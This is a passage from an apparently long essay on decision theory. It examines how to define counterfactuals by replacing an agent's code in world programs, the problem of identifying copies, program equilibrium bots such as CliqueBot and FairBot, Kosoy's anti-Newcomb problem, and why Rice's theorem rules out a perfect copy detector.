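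Suppose a world program contains these rules, a starting grid, and a line that reads a utility off the grid after a certain number of steps. The agent exists only as a region of the starting grid, where a computer made of such gates runs it. The program has only a few lines of code, all of which apply to every cell, so replacing any of them would change the physics of the whole world.

One could replace that region with another pattern that sends the signal for a chosen action. The new pattern would have to send its signal at the right moment without releasing stray live cells that disturb the surroundings. Even if this works, a second computer elsewhere in the grid may run the same agent on gates of a different design, so its cells would look nothing like the replaced region.

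*Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, defends a form of replacement. Faced with the question of what counts as a subprogram in a Game of Life grid, its author answered that replacement did not create this problem. An agent that follows functional decision theory would also have to recognize its own decision function if it were running inside a Game of Life simulation. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers functional decision theory, but it doesn't supply a way to find the agent, and the author did not claim to have one.

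### Whether a physical process computes one definite function

Functional decision theory depends on facts about which things compute which functions. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), all instantiations of a function vary together in the scenarios the agent imagines. MacAskill doubts that there is any objective fact about what counts as an instantiation.

MacAskill asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, and the two calculators run different algorithms. If a minus sign abroad means that a number is positive, they run the same algorithm in different notation. He thinks there are only two physical processes, plus our choice of how to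 read their displays. The same would hold for an agent and a predictor who simulates it. The agent should then one-box under one reading of the predictor's symbols and two-box under another, and nothing makes either reading correct.

One commenter replied that the foreign calculator depends on the ordinary one's function under both readings. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5. The same reply works for a world program. Suppose a predictor returns 2 when the agent one-boxes and 1 when it two-boxes, and the world fills the opaque box when the predictor returns 2. An editor who tries an action a, where a is 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, should replace the predictor with 3 − a. The opaque box is then full exactly when a is 1, whether or not anyone describes the predictor as running the agent's algorithm. The calculator example is a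 good argument against requiring identical outputs, but it doesn't show that the dependence between the outputs is a matter of interpretation.

A world program also avoids some of the trouble because its programming language fixes what each symbol does, so `agent2() == 2` has only one interpretation. But someone writing a world program for a real situation has to decide what the physical processes in it compute, and so does someone looking for the agent in a Game of Life grid.

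MacAskill has a more serious argument about these cases. On most accounts of physical computation, a process performs a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's states. There are many possible mappings, so a single process may perform many computations at once. Perhaps some part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings. If the agent's output were different, the economy would then have to be different too, and the agent would choose between boxes partly on the basis of irrelevant economic changes.

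Defenders of functional decision theory can say that a good account of computation would exclude such matches. One of them argued that we need such an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering plausibly depends on which computations occur in it. That argument gives a reason to look for an account but doesn't provide one. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that both main papers on the theory admit to lacking a full account of counterpossibles, and MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" for much the same reason.

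One way to exclude accidental matches is to require that a mapping also work for inputs the agent did not receive. A sector of the economy might match one run of the agent by luck, but it is very unlikely to match what the agent would do with thousands of other observations. This requirement helps with agents that follow policies, but not with a constant program like `agent()`, which takes no inputs and always returns the same number.

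## Replacing programs that are not copies

A test for copies can also accept too much. *Over-substitution* means replacing a part of the world that does not depend on the agent's decision. The accidental match with the US economy in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is an example.

The same error appears in very small programs. Extensional equivalence requires only equal outputs, and an agent without inputs has just one output. If `agent()` returns 1, it is therefore equivalent to the literal `1`, to `3 - 2`, and to every other expression that evaluates to 1. Suppose an outside analyst, who can run any program to the end, examines this world:

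```
def world():
    bonus = 1
    return (3 if agent() == 2 else 5) * bonus
```

The program returns 5 for an agent that returns 1 and 3 for an agent that returns 2. These are the intended values of the two actions, and replacing only the call to `agent()` produces them.

Now suppose that the agent returns 1 and the analyst replaces every expression equivalent to it. To evaluate action 2, the analyst writes 2 in place of `agent()` and also in place of the 1 assigned to `bonus`:

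```
def world():
    bonus = 2
    return (3 if 2 == 2 else 5) * bonus
```

This returns 6, while action 1 scores 5, so action 2 looks best. But no agent can get 6 from the original program, and an agent that returned 2 would get 3.

If the agent returns 2 instead, the analyst leaves `bonus` unchanged but replaces the literal `2` in the comparison. Evaluating action 1 then turns the comparison into `1 == 1`, which succeeds, so the program returns 3 where it should return 5. Action 2 also scores 3, so the choice appears not to matter.

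| What the analyst replaces | Score for action 1 | Score for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the call to `agent()` | 5 | 3 |
| Everything equivalent to an agent that returns 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Everything equivalent to an agent that returns 2 | 3 | 3 |

The set of "copies" therefore depends on the decision the analyst is trying to evaluate. An agent that applied this procedure to itself would need to know its own output before it could list what to replace. It could assume an output and check whether the procedure recommends it. If it assumes 1, the procedure recommends 2, and if it assumes 2, the result is a tie. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the lower number, it goes back to 1 and never settles. If it favors the higher number, it settles on 2 and receives 3, although 5 was available.

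Giving the actions unusual names helps only a little. If the actions are 101 and 102, the bonus of 1 no longer equals either of them. But the world program has to name an action to check for it, so it now contains the comparison `agent() == 102`. For an agent that returns 102, the analyst replaces both sides of that comparison, and the two actions tie as before.

Requiring a proof of equivalence doesn't help the analyst either, since proofs also match the agent with unrelated programs that return the same number. Even the stricter test of rewriting programs into a normal form can fail. If the agent's code is `return 3 - 2`, simplifying it gives `return 1`, and nothing then distinguishes the agent from a constant. (Whether such a simple program deserves to be called an agent is a separate question.)

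### How far inputs help

A program is less likely to match an agent by accident when the agent can receive many different inputs. With two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs, a program that chose its output for each input by tossing a coin would match a given agent on every input about once in a million tries. Dai's two numbered copies have only four possible policies, so the same kind of program would match them one time in four.

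But most programs don't assign their outputs by tossing coins. Suppose an agent reads the outdoor temperature, in whole degrees from 0 to 40, and buys heating oil when the reading is below 18. In the same world, a thermostat receives the same reading and turns on a greenhouse heater when it is below 18. Both programs return 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are about 2.2 trillion possible policies for 41 readings, but only 42 of them return 1 below some threshold and 0 otherwise. Two programs that use a threshold can easily share the same one, especially if people tend to choose the same few temperatures.

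The analyst would then treat the thermostat as a copy of the agent. To evaluate the policy of never buying oil, the analyst would also have to assume that the greenhouse heater stays off for good, and the dead plants would count against a decision about oil.

Adding more inputs does not rule out accidental matches for an agent that ignores those inputs. For example, an agent that refuses every offer has the same policy as every program that always returns "no". An agent with a simple policy will have more accidental matches than one with an elaborate policy, so the list of programs to replace still depends on what the agent decides.

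A longer list of inputs also makes the test stricter for real copies. Suppose a twin has a fault that affects only one input, and that input never arises. The twin behaves exactly like the agent in every situation that occurs, but it still fails the test, which brings back under-substitution.

### Relations finer than equal output

Perhaps the analyst should require more than equal output. Computer scientists have looked for a stricter relation between programs. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, so they compute the same function, but most programmers regard them as different algorithms. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006) describes the range of possible answers. At one extreme, no two programs express the same algorithm, and at the other, all programs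 that perform the same operation do. Yanofsky considers the choice subjective.

In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". In *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions* (2014), Bergstra and Middelburg accept that a relation may capture the idea only to some degree, and define one for very simple programs that turn bit strings of one fixed length into bit strings of another. They don't claim to have settled what an algorithm is. An analyst who only wants to avoid replacing the bonus may not need a complete answer, but each of the obvious candidates also gets some cases wrong.

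One candidate is *shared origin*, which counts a program as a copy only if it and the agent descend from the same source. This correctly excludes the thermostat if its manufacturer had nothing to do with the agent, and it includes a twin made by copying the agent's code. But it misses programs with separate histories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. The calculators would give the same answers without any common ancestor. Two species could also arrive at the same decision theory independently, and a member of one could then face a member of the other in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

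Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) gives a further reason to doubt that a shared origin explains the match. As with the calculators on Mars and Venus, once an observer knows both machines' physical states, a correlation between those states adds no information, yet the outputs still match. Shared origin is also too broad a criterion on Earth, where any two calculators probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. An analyst would have to say how recent or specific the common origin must be.

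*Shared intermediate steps* are another candidate. Suppose the oil-buying agent arrives at its answer by forecasting prices and comparing costs, whereas the thermostat compares one number with 18. They have the same policy but reach it by different steps, so this test correctly leaves the thermostat alone. The test fails for Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller one. Blass and colleagues describe a variant that uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number instead. Starting with 5 and 8, the two versions work through these pairs:

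| Version | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Remainder | (5, 8), (3, 5), (2, 3), (1, 2) |
| Distance to the nearest multiple | (5, 8), (2, 5), (1, 2) |

Both return 1, but they share no intermediate pair. People still call both the Euclidean algorithm. If an agent's decision depended on a greatest common divisor and a predictor used the other version, the prediction would match the decision for a good mathematical reason. A test that required shared steps would not replace the prediction.

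What counts as a step also depends on the level of detail. Blass and colleagues compare the division version with an older one that subtracts repeatedly, taking several steps to do what division does in one. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program. An analyst would then find a copy by comparing the machine's steps, but not by comparing the original programs.

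The last candidate is *similarity of code*. It correctly separates a deliberating agent from the literal `1`, and it can identify a pasted copy with a few harmless lines added. The correlator described earlier takes a similar approach, but it also requires a proof that the outputs are equal. Similarity alone can mislead because programs with similar code can behave differently. The earlier program `S` accepts an offer if the total is more than 10 dollars. Changing the `10` to `90` changes only one character, but the two versions give different answers for every offer from 11 to 90 dollars.

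Small changes can also add up to a different program. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion and merging the results. If each stack holds one paper, this is mergesort, and if one stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but doing so repeatedly turns mergesort into insertion sort. The same problem arises if someone raises the threshold in `S` from 10 dollars to 1,000, one dollar at a time. If each program counts as a copy of the one before it, and a copy of a copy is a copy, then the last program counts as a copy of `S`. If the analyst instead limits how much the code may differ from `S`, there will be two almost identical programs, and the analyst will replace only one of them.

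Crude comparisons of code can still be useful when there is little time to compute. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast episode, the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated if they found a particular string of characters in the opponent's code, which stood for a promise to cooperate, and defected otherwise. A program could contain the string and defect anyway. Filan doubts that the approach quite makes sense on reflection, but thinks that such tricks can be better than nothing.

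Combining the candidates might work better than using any one of them, but the analyst would still need a reason to choose a particular combination. Blass and colleagues argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on one's purpose. For example, a difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not to someone programming a larger computer. In decision theory, the purpose is to find out what else would be different if the agent's output were different. To judge whether a relation serves that purpose, the analyst must already know which programs should change.

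### Equal outputs and dependence

In *What Program Are You?* (2009), Robin Hanson raised a similar worry about what counts as the agent's own program. If agents choose as though they controlled the output of the computation they implement, the recommended choice depends on which computation that is. An agent that took the laws of physics to be its program would choose as though it controlled every physical object. If every distinct physical state counted as a different program, the agent would control only its own present state.

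Yudkowsky replied that an agent shouldn't need to settle on one description. When a calculator shows 6 after someone enters 3 + 3, an observer can take this as a fact about 3 + 3, about 2 × 3, or about what circuits of that design do. Each description may suggest different things about another calculator, but sound reasoning from any of them will not produce contradictions. On this view, the agent supposes that one particular formula has a certain output and works out what follows by general mathematical reasoning, rather than listing similar computations and assuming that they all match. This removes the need for a test for copies, but it requires a way to reason about false mathematical statements, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was an unsolved problem. Another participant pointed out that anyone without such a method still has to decide whether a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma controls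 an opponent that runs the same program on different data.

Yudkowsky and Soares later required that an agent imagine changes in "all and only" the things that depend on its decision procedure's output. The word "only" rules out over-substitution. They say that two systems depend on a function when both compute it. If giving the same output were enough to count as computing the same function, this criterion by itself would include the bonus. But they also exclude coincidences. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

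The bonus would still be 1 if the agent returned 2, and this seems to be the right reason for leaving it alone. However, this reason relies on a judgment about what would happen if the agent returned 2, which the replacement procedure was supposed to supply.

A perfect test for equal output would therefore not define the replacement counterfactual, even if somebody could build one. Suppose the world contains both the bonus and the contrary predictor from the discussion of MacAskill's calculators. The predictor returns 2 when the agent returns 1, and 1 when the agent returns 2. For an agent that returns 1, the test would correctly show that the bonus equals the agent's output and that the prediction does not. An analyst who relied on these results would replace the bonus and leave the prediction, even though only the prediction depends on the decision.

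## Programs that read the agent's code

The world programs above run the agent, or run other code that returns the same output. A world can also contain *quoted code*, which is the agent's source text when another program holds it as data to compare, analyse or simulate. Dai's own program for counterfactual mugging, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, works this way. In the simplified version given earlier, Omega predicted the agent by calling `S("heads")`. In the original, the prediction comes from a routine that receives the agent as an argument. A program equivalent to Dai's is:

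```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

If `Omega_Predict` is always right, paying is worth 5,050 dollars on average and refusing is worth 100, as in the simplified version.

A procedure that looks only for calls to the agent finds one, in the heads branch. The `S` in the tails branch is an argument, so the procedure doesn't replace it, and the prediction stays the same whichever action the procedure tries. If Omega predicts payment, paying is worth 5,050 on average and refusing is worth 5,100. If Omega predicts refusal, the values are 50 and 100. Refusing looks better by 50 in both cases, so the agent refuses and averages 100.

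The obvious repair is to replace the argument too, so that `Omega_Predict` receives a constant program that pays or one that refuses. This gives the correct 5,050 and 100 if `Omega_Predict` simply runs whatever program it receives. But other predictors might work differently, and Dai's agent has to look inside the routine to estimate how much its choice affects the prediction. The effect can be very small. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment from an agent that pays, and q the probability that it predicts payment from one that refuses. Paying is better when

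$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10000\,(p-q) > \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100$$

which means that p must exceed q by more than one percentage point.

### Three opponents that hold the agent's text

Whether the procedure should replace quoted code depends on what the program holding the code does with it. In the following Prisoner's Dilemma, `AGENT_TEXT` is the source text of `agent()`, and `opponent` stands for any one of the three functions below it:

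```
def world():
    mine = agent()
    theirs = opponent(AGENT_TEXT)
    return PAYOFF[mine, theirs]

def text_reader(text):
    return "C" if text == STORED_TEXT else "D"

def hash_reader(text):
    return "C" if hash(text) == STORED_HASH else "D"

def simulator(text):
    return run(text)
```

The text reader has its own copy of the agent's source and cooperates if the two texts match. The hash reader does the same with a hash, a short number computed from a text so that almost any change to the text changes the number. The simulator runs the text and copies the agent's move.

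Suppose that the agent in fact cooperates. An outside analyst replaces the call to `agent()` with C and then with D. The analyst can also replace all quoted copies of the agent's source with the text of a constant program that returns the same action, or can leave them alone. The table gives the value of C first and the value of D second:

| Opponent | Quoted code replaced | Quoted code left alone | Correct values |
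|---|---|---|---|
| Text reader | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Hash reader | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Simulator | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 |

The text reader cooperates in every edited program if the analyst replaces both texts, because they still match. Replacing only the argument would break the match and give values of 0 and 1. The analyst's search doesn't find the hash reader's stored number, because that number contains none of the agent's text. The constant program has a different hash, so the opponent defects and the computed value of cooperation is 0. Cooperation is the only action whose value can be checked, since the agent in fact cooperates, and it gets 2 rather than 0.

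Leaving the text unchanged works for the hash reader but gives the wrong answer for the simulator. The simulator still runs the agent's real code, which cooperates, so defecting seems to earn 3. An agent that trusted this figure would defect, the simulator would copy it, and both would get 1.

The correct values are based on the assumption that the agent's text stays the same and only its output varies. The hash of a text doesn't depend on what the text returns, but the result of simulating it does. For a programmer choosing which program to install, the text does vary. If the hash reader's stored number is already fixed, a programmer who installs `return "C"` gets 0 and one who installs `return "D"` gets 1, as in the first column.

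An opponent can both hash the agent's text and simulate it. Suppose it defects if the hash is wrong and otherwise copies the result of the simulation. Against an agent that cooperates, the correct values are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Replacing the text gives 0 and 1, and leaving it alone gives 2 and 3, so neither rule gets both values right. The analyst would have to leave the text in place for the hash and replace the result of `run(text)` with the action. That is easy in a two-line program, but no general method can work out how every possible program uses the code it reads.

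### Program equilibrium

Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source text and then chooses its player's move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace the best-known example, which they call CliqueBot, to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It can produce its own text for the comparison by quining. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets a payoff of 2. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot then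 defects.

Two CliqueBots cooperate only if they are written identically. In Filan's interview, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of them would make both defect, as would writing one as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Howard's and McAfee's original versions would have defected against each other, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee gave a formula from recursion theory. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

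When a CliqueBot plays against its twin, the opponent both reads the agent's code and is a copy of the agent. An analyst who leaves the opponent unchanged calculates payoffs of 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and one who replaces only the text that the opponent reads calculates 0 and 1. The correct values are 2 and 1, as in any twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent runs the same code as the agent on the same input.

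Instead of comparing texts, a program can simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore use proofs about behavior. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. They give it unlimited time to search, but also describe versions with a limit. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

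It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem settles the matter. If PA proves that "a proof of φ exists" implies φ, then according to the theorem PA also proves φ. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does:

1. The code of the second program guarantees that if PA proves A, then B is true. The code of the first guarantees that if PA proves B, then A is true.
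2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
4. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Nothing in the argument requires the two texts to match, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages.

Replacing the text that FairBot reads gives the correct values. FairBot can prove that the constant C cooperates and that the constant D doesn't, so the values are 2 and 1. However, replacement doesn't always work, even when the program reading the code reasons about behavior. LaVictoire and colleagues also define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and, in a slightly stronger theory, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Because of the second condition,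 PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators and gets 3.

Suppose the agent is FairBot and the opponent is PrudentBot. Both cooperate, and the agent gets 2. To evaluate C, the analyst replaces the agent's text with a constant that always cooperates. PrudentBot defects against that constant, so C comes out at 0. Replacing the text with a constant that always defects gives 1 for D. Leaving the text alone gives 2 for C and 3 for D, which is also wrong, because PrudentBot wouldn't have found a proof of cooperation if the agent had defected.

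Replacing the agent with a policy helps in this case. The agent receives the opponent's text as input, so the analyst can use a table that returns C for PrudentBot's text and D for any other. PrudentBot can easily prove what this table does, and it cooperates. If the entry for PrudentBot is changed to D, PrudentBot defects. The values are then 2 for C and 1 for D, as they should be. But a table has its own text and hash, so this doesn't help with the hash reader.

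Excluding the hash reader as an unfair problem would narrow the set of worlds that need a replacement rule, but the mixed opponent and PrudentBot would still need one. The case for excluding it is that, as Filan notes, one can make any decision theory look bad by inventing somebody who punches whoever follows it and pays everyone else a million dollars. Oesterheld thinks that most people would want the outcome of a fair problem to depend on the agent's behavior, but doubts that this condition is sufficient. Behavior is also hard to define when the inputs are themselves programs. Filan observes that the two wordings of CliqueBot already behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. He suggests building up the definition from simple programs that count as impartial.

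### Running time, memory and heat

Some parts of a world depend on how the agent computes its answer. The tournament that Filan recalled was for short JavaScript programs, and it disqualified any program that ran for too long. Suppose that an agent enters a similar tournament, simulates its opponent, exceeds the time limit and scores 0. Replacing the agent with the constant C or D, which returns a move immediately, might give a score of 2 or 1 respectively, although the agent itself scores 0.

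The same thing happens if the world program checks how much memory the agent uses or how much it heats the processor. Such checks don't require access to the agent's code, because a thermometer next to the computer can detect the heat. Replacing the code has side effects because it removes every intermediate step along with the output that the analyst wanted to change.

An outside analyst can avoid most of this by running the agent's code, discarding its answer and then using the constant:

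```
def agent_returning(action):
    agent()
    return action
```

The edited world now has the new action but the same running time, memory use and heat as the original. An agent can't evaluate its own options this way, because it would call itself before it had finished deciding. It could instead compare programs that wait for a fixed time before they act. Vanessa Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) includes such a rule, in which each candidate program idles for as long as the agent spends choosing among them.

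Neither method handles an agent whose running time depends on its answer. Suppose the agent first makes a check that takes a second. If the check succeeds, the agent returns 1, and otherwise it searches for an hour and returns 2. In fact, the check succeeds. In the edited program above, the agent would still take a second to return 2, because the edit changes only the output. A person might reasonably expect it to take an hour, since the original program returns 2 only after the search. To get the hour, the analyst would have to change the result of the check instead of the output, and the world program doesn't specify which change "if the agent had returned 2" refers to.

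### Letting the code vary with the action

Jessica Taylor has defended a different way to understand the supposition, which she calls *policy-dependent source code*. A robot might learn that its source code is A and then take action X. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y instead, it would have had different code, such as B, and would never have learned that its code was A. This view avoids the impossible supposition that A returns Y, but it makes what the robot observes at the start depend on what it would do later.

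On this view, the hash reader's correct values change. Suppose the agent cooperates and the stored hash stays fixed. Cooperation is worth 2. If the agent had defected, its code would have had a different hash, the opponent would have defected too, and the agent would have got 1, so the agent seems right to cooperate. Now suppose the agent defects and the stored hash is that of its actual code. Defection is worth 3, and cooperation would have changed the hash and earned 0. This agent also seems right to defect, so the view doesn't favor either action.

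The result also depends on how the opponent got the hash. If its programmer computed the hash from the agent's code, different code would have led to a different stored hash. The stored hash would still match the code, and the values would again be 2 and 3. One critic of Taylor's view raised a more general objection, that changing the code creates a conflict with whatever process produced it, so the contradiction only moves further back. Taylor replied that the supposition has consequences for the past. If the robot's code was B, its programmers wrote B, and something earlier must also have been different, perhaps as far back as the initial conditions of the universe.

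This answer makes the alternatives coherent, but they may be poor guides to action. The critic imagined an agent that has chosen between left and right many times. It has always gone left and received 10, and going right would have given it 5. The agent's code picks left, so to evaluate going right, the agent must imagine having code that picks right despite this history. The most plausible world with such code might be very different from the real one, and going right might yield 100 there. The agent would then go right in the real world and get 5.

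Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine that code which always picks the best option picks right. That may be so, but the reply doesn't address the critic's worry, which was about the payoff in the imagined world. A more promising suggestion is to change the code as little as possible, by replacing A with a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the view and acknowledged that the theory was not yet worked out. If nothing else in the world changes, this version is still code replacement, with A′ as the replacement instead of a constant. It would handle PrudentBot well, for example, since A′ responds to every other opponent as A does, but even one new line changes the code's hash.

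### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy's essay argues that an agent needs more than its source code to locate itself in the world. Her main example is the *anti-Newcomb problem*. Omega fills the boxes as usual, except that it ignores the player and simulates an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT):

```
def world():
    prediction = run(UDT_TEXT)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
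    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

`UDT_TEXT` is a UDT agent's own quoted code, which a simulator runs. The agent therefore treats the prediction as depending on its choice, takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Any other agent can treat the prediction as fixed, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. Kosoy concludes that a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself to use another theory if it could, and that this is a sign that something is wrong with UDT.

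*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post by drnickbone, had described the same problem with Omega simulating an agent that follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). The post argues that the problem is fair because the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. Commenters disagreed. One pointed out that only a TDT agent has to wonder whether it is the simulation, a disadvantage that comes from what the agent is rather than from anything it chooses.

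Another proposed a solution. Suppose that two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment giving the program's name, and that Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice sees that the simulated code is identical to hers, so she takes one box. Bob sees a difference, so he can take both boxes and get 1,001,000. If Alice and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, their situations are symmetrical because each faces a program that differs only in the comment, so they should cooperate.

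Bob can consistently treat the same code as a copy in one game and as a different program in the other, because the inputs differ. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated Alice sees her own code, while Bob sees code that differs from his. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both see code that differs from their own. If the policy is to take one box when the code is identical and both boxes when it differs, Bob's two-boxing doesn't change the simulation's answer. The post's author worried that programs that distinguish themselves from near copies in this way might end up like CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact clones. There is also still a version of the problem for each variant in which Omega simulates that variant.

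Kosoy's solution is to identify the agent by its *origin*. A *precursor*, which could be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, produces a *successor*, and the successor evaluates policies by asking what would happen if the precursor had produced a program with that policy. In one version, the successor picks the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big(U() \mid P() = T_f\big)$$

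where U() is the utility that the world program returns, P() is the program that the precursor produces, and T_f is a lookup table for f. The table matters. If the agent supposed only that the precursor had produced some program that takes one box, this might be evidence that programs reasoning by Kosoy's formula take one box. Omega's simulation might use that formula too, and the agent would be back to one-boxing. A lookup table doesn't reason by any formula, so it gives no such evidence.

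In the anti-Newcomb problem, `UDT_TEXT` did not come from the precursor, so the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. But Omega can also simulate the new theory. Call the correct theory XDT, whatever it turns out to be, and suppose that Omega fills the boxes according to what an XDT agent would do. Kosoy holds that an XDT agent should take both boxes and get 1,000. One commenter objected that an XDT agent could get 1,000,000 by taking one box.

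Kosoy answered that Omega uses XDT whatever the precursor builds, so the precursor can't affect the opaque box, and a successor that takes both boxes always gets 1,000 more. The commenter replied that this already assumes what XDT does. However, Kosoy defines the correct theory as one that a precursor could not improve on by building something else. If XDT took one box, a precursor could do better by building a two-boxer, so two-boxing is the only answer that fits her definition. The disagreement is therefore about the definition. Anyone who thinks the agent in `world2()` should take one box because `agent2()` returns the same output will want to know why it should matter where the matching program came from.

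Another commenter worried that agents which identify themselves by origin would fail to cooperate with copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy replied that two XDT agents would cooperate if their precursors were symmetrical, since supposing that one precursor produces a cooperator would determine what the other produces. Dai applied this to a human-built artificial intelligence (AI) that meets an alien one in space, where each side must decide whether to build up arms. Whether the human-built AI holds back would depend on how strongly it thinks its designers' choices correlate with the alien designers'. Kosoy agreed. Identifying the agent by origin therefore still requires a way to tell which computations depend on one another, but these are now the designers' computations.

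Dai also noticed that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn its actual output. The successor would then know that every other supposition about that output was false, which is the difficulty that replacing code was meant to avoid. Kosoy suggested that the successor could evaluate these suppositions using only as much computing power as the precursor had, but said the idea needed more thought.

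## Why no algorithm finds every copy

Every repair so far requires someone to recognize which programs compute the agent's decision. An analyst can often do this by inspection when the world program is ten lines long. For longer programs, a *copy detector* would help. This is a program `is_copy` that takes the text of any program and returns `True` if that program is extensionally equivalent to the agent and `False` otherwise. A general theorem about programs implies that nobody can write one that is always right.

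### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes. Two programs are equivalent, meaning they compute the same function, if they run forever on the same inputs and return the same output on every other input. "Returns 1 on every input" and "is equivalent to the agent" depend only on the function. "Contains a `while` loop" does not, since programs with and without loops can compute the same function.

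By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides a property of this kind unless all programs have it or none do. Deciding a property means halting on every program text with the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the theorem in this form, while Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) stated it for the set of numbers that a program returns over all its inputs.

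Some programs are equivalent to a given agent and others are not, so the theorem rules out a perfect copy detector. A direct proof is short. Take the earlier agent `S`, which accepts an offer if its two parts add up to more than 10 dollars. Let `M` be any program without inputs, and write:

```
def T(x, y):
    M()
    return S(x, y)
```

If `M` halts, `T` returns whatever `S` returns. If `M` runs forever, `T` never returns, although `S` always does. So `T` is equivalent to `S` exactly when `M` halts. Anyone with the text of `M` can write `T` and give it to the detector, whose answer would reveal whether `M` halts.

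No program can settle that question for every `M`. Suppose that a program called `halts` could. Since a program can obtain its own text by quining, somebody could write:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(CONTRARY_TEXT):
        while True: pass
```

This program loops forever if `halts` returns `True` for it and stops at once if `halts` returns `False`, so `halts` is wrong either way.

The proof uses only the fact that `S` returns something on at least one input, so it rules out a perfect detector even for one very simple agent, such as an agent that always returns 1. For example, suppose `M` searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists, but a perfect detector would have to settle the question to classify `T`.

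The replacement procedure handles `T` correctly whether or not `M` halts, because `T` calls `S` by name and the procedure can replace that call. Programs that compute the agent's decision without calling the agent are harder to handle.

### Inputs and halting

Some comparisons are easy. If two programs without inputs are both certain to halt, an analyst can run them and compare the results. Programs that take inputs can be just as manageable, provided that they always halt and that there are finitely many inputs. Suppose that each part of an offer to `S` is between 0 and 1,000 dollars. There are then 1,002,001 possible offers, and a computer can try them all and compare the two tables. (As the thermostat example showed, matching tables don't establish that one program depends on the other.)

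If the offers have no upper limit, the table is never complete. An analyst who tries the offers one by one will eventually find a difference if there is one, but a long run of agreement doesn't guarantee that the next offer will agree too. Consider this program:

```
def S_watch(x, y):
    limit = 10
    if halts_within(M_TEXT, x):
        limit = x + y
    return 1 if x + y > limit else 2
```

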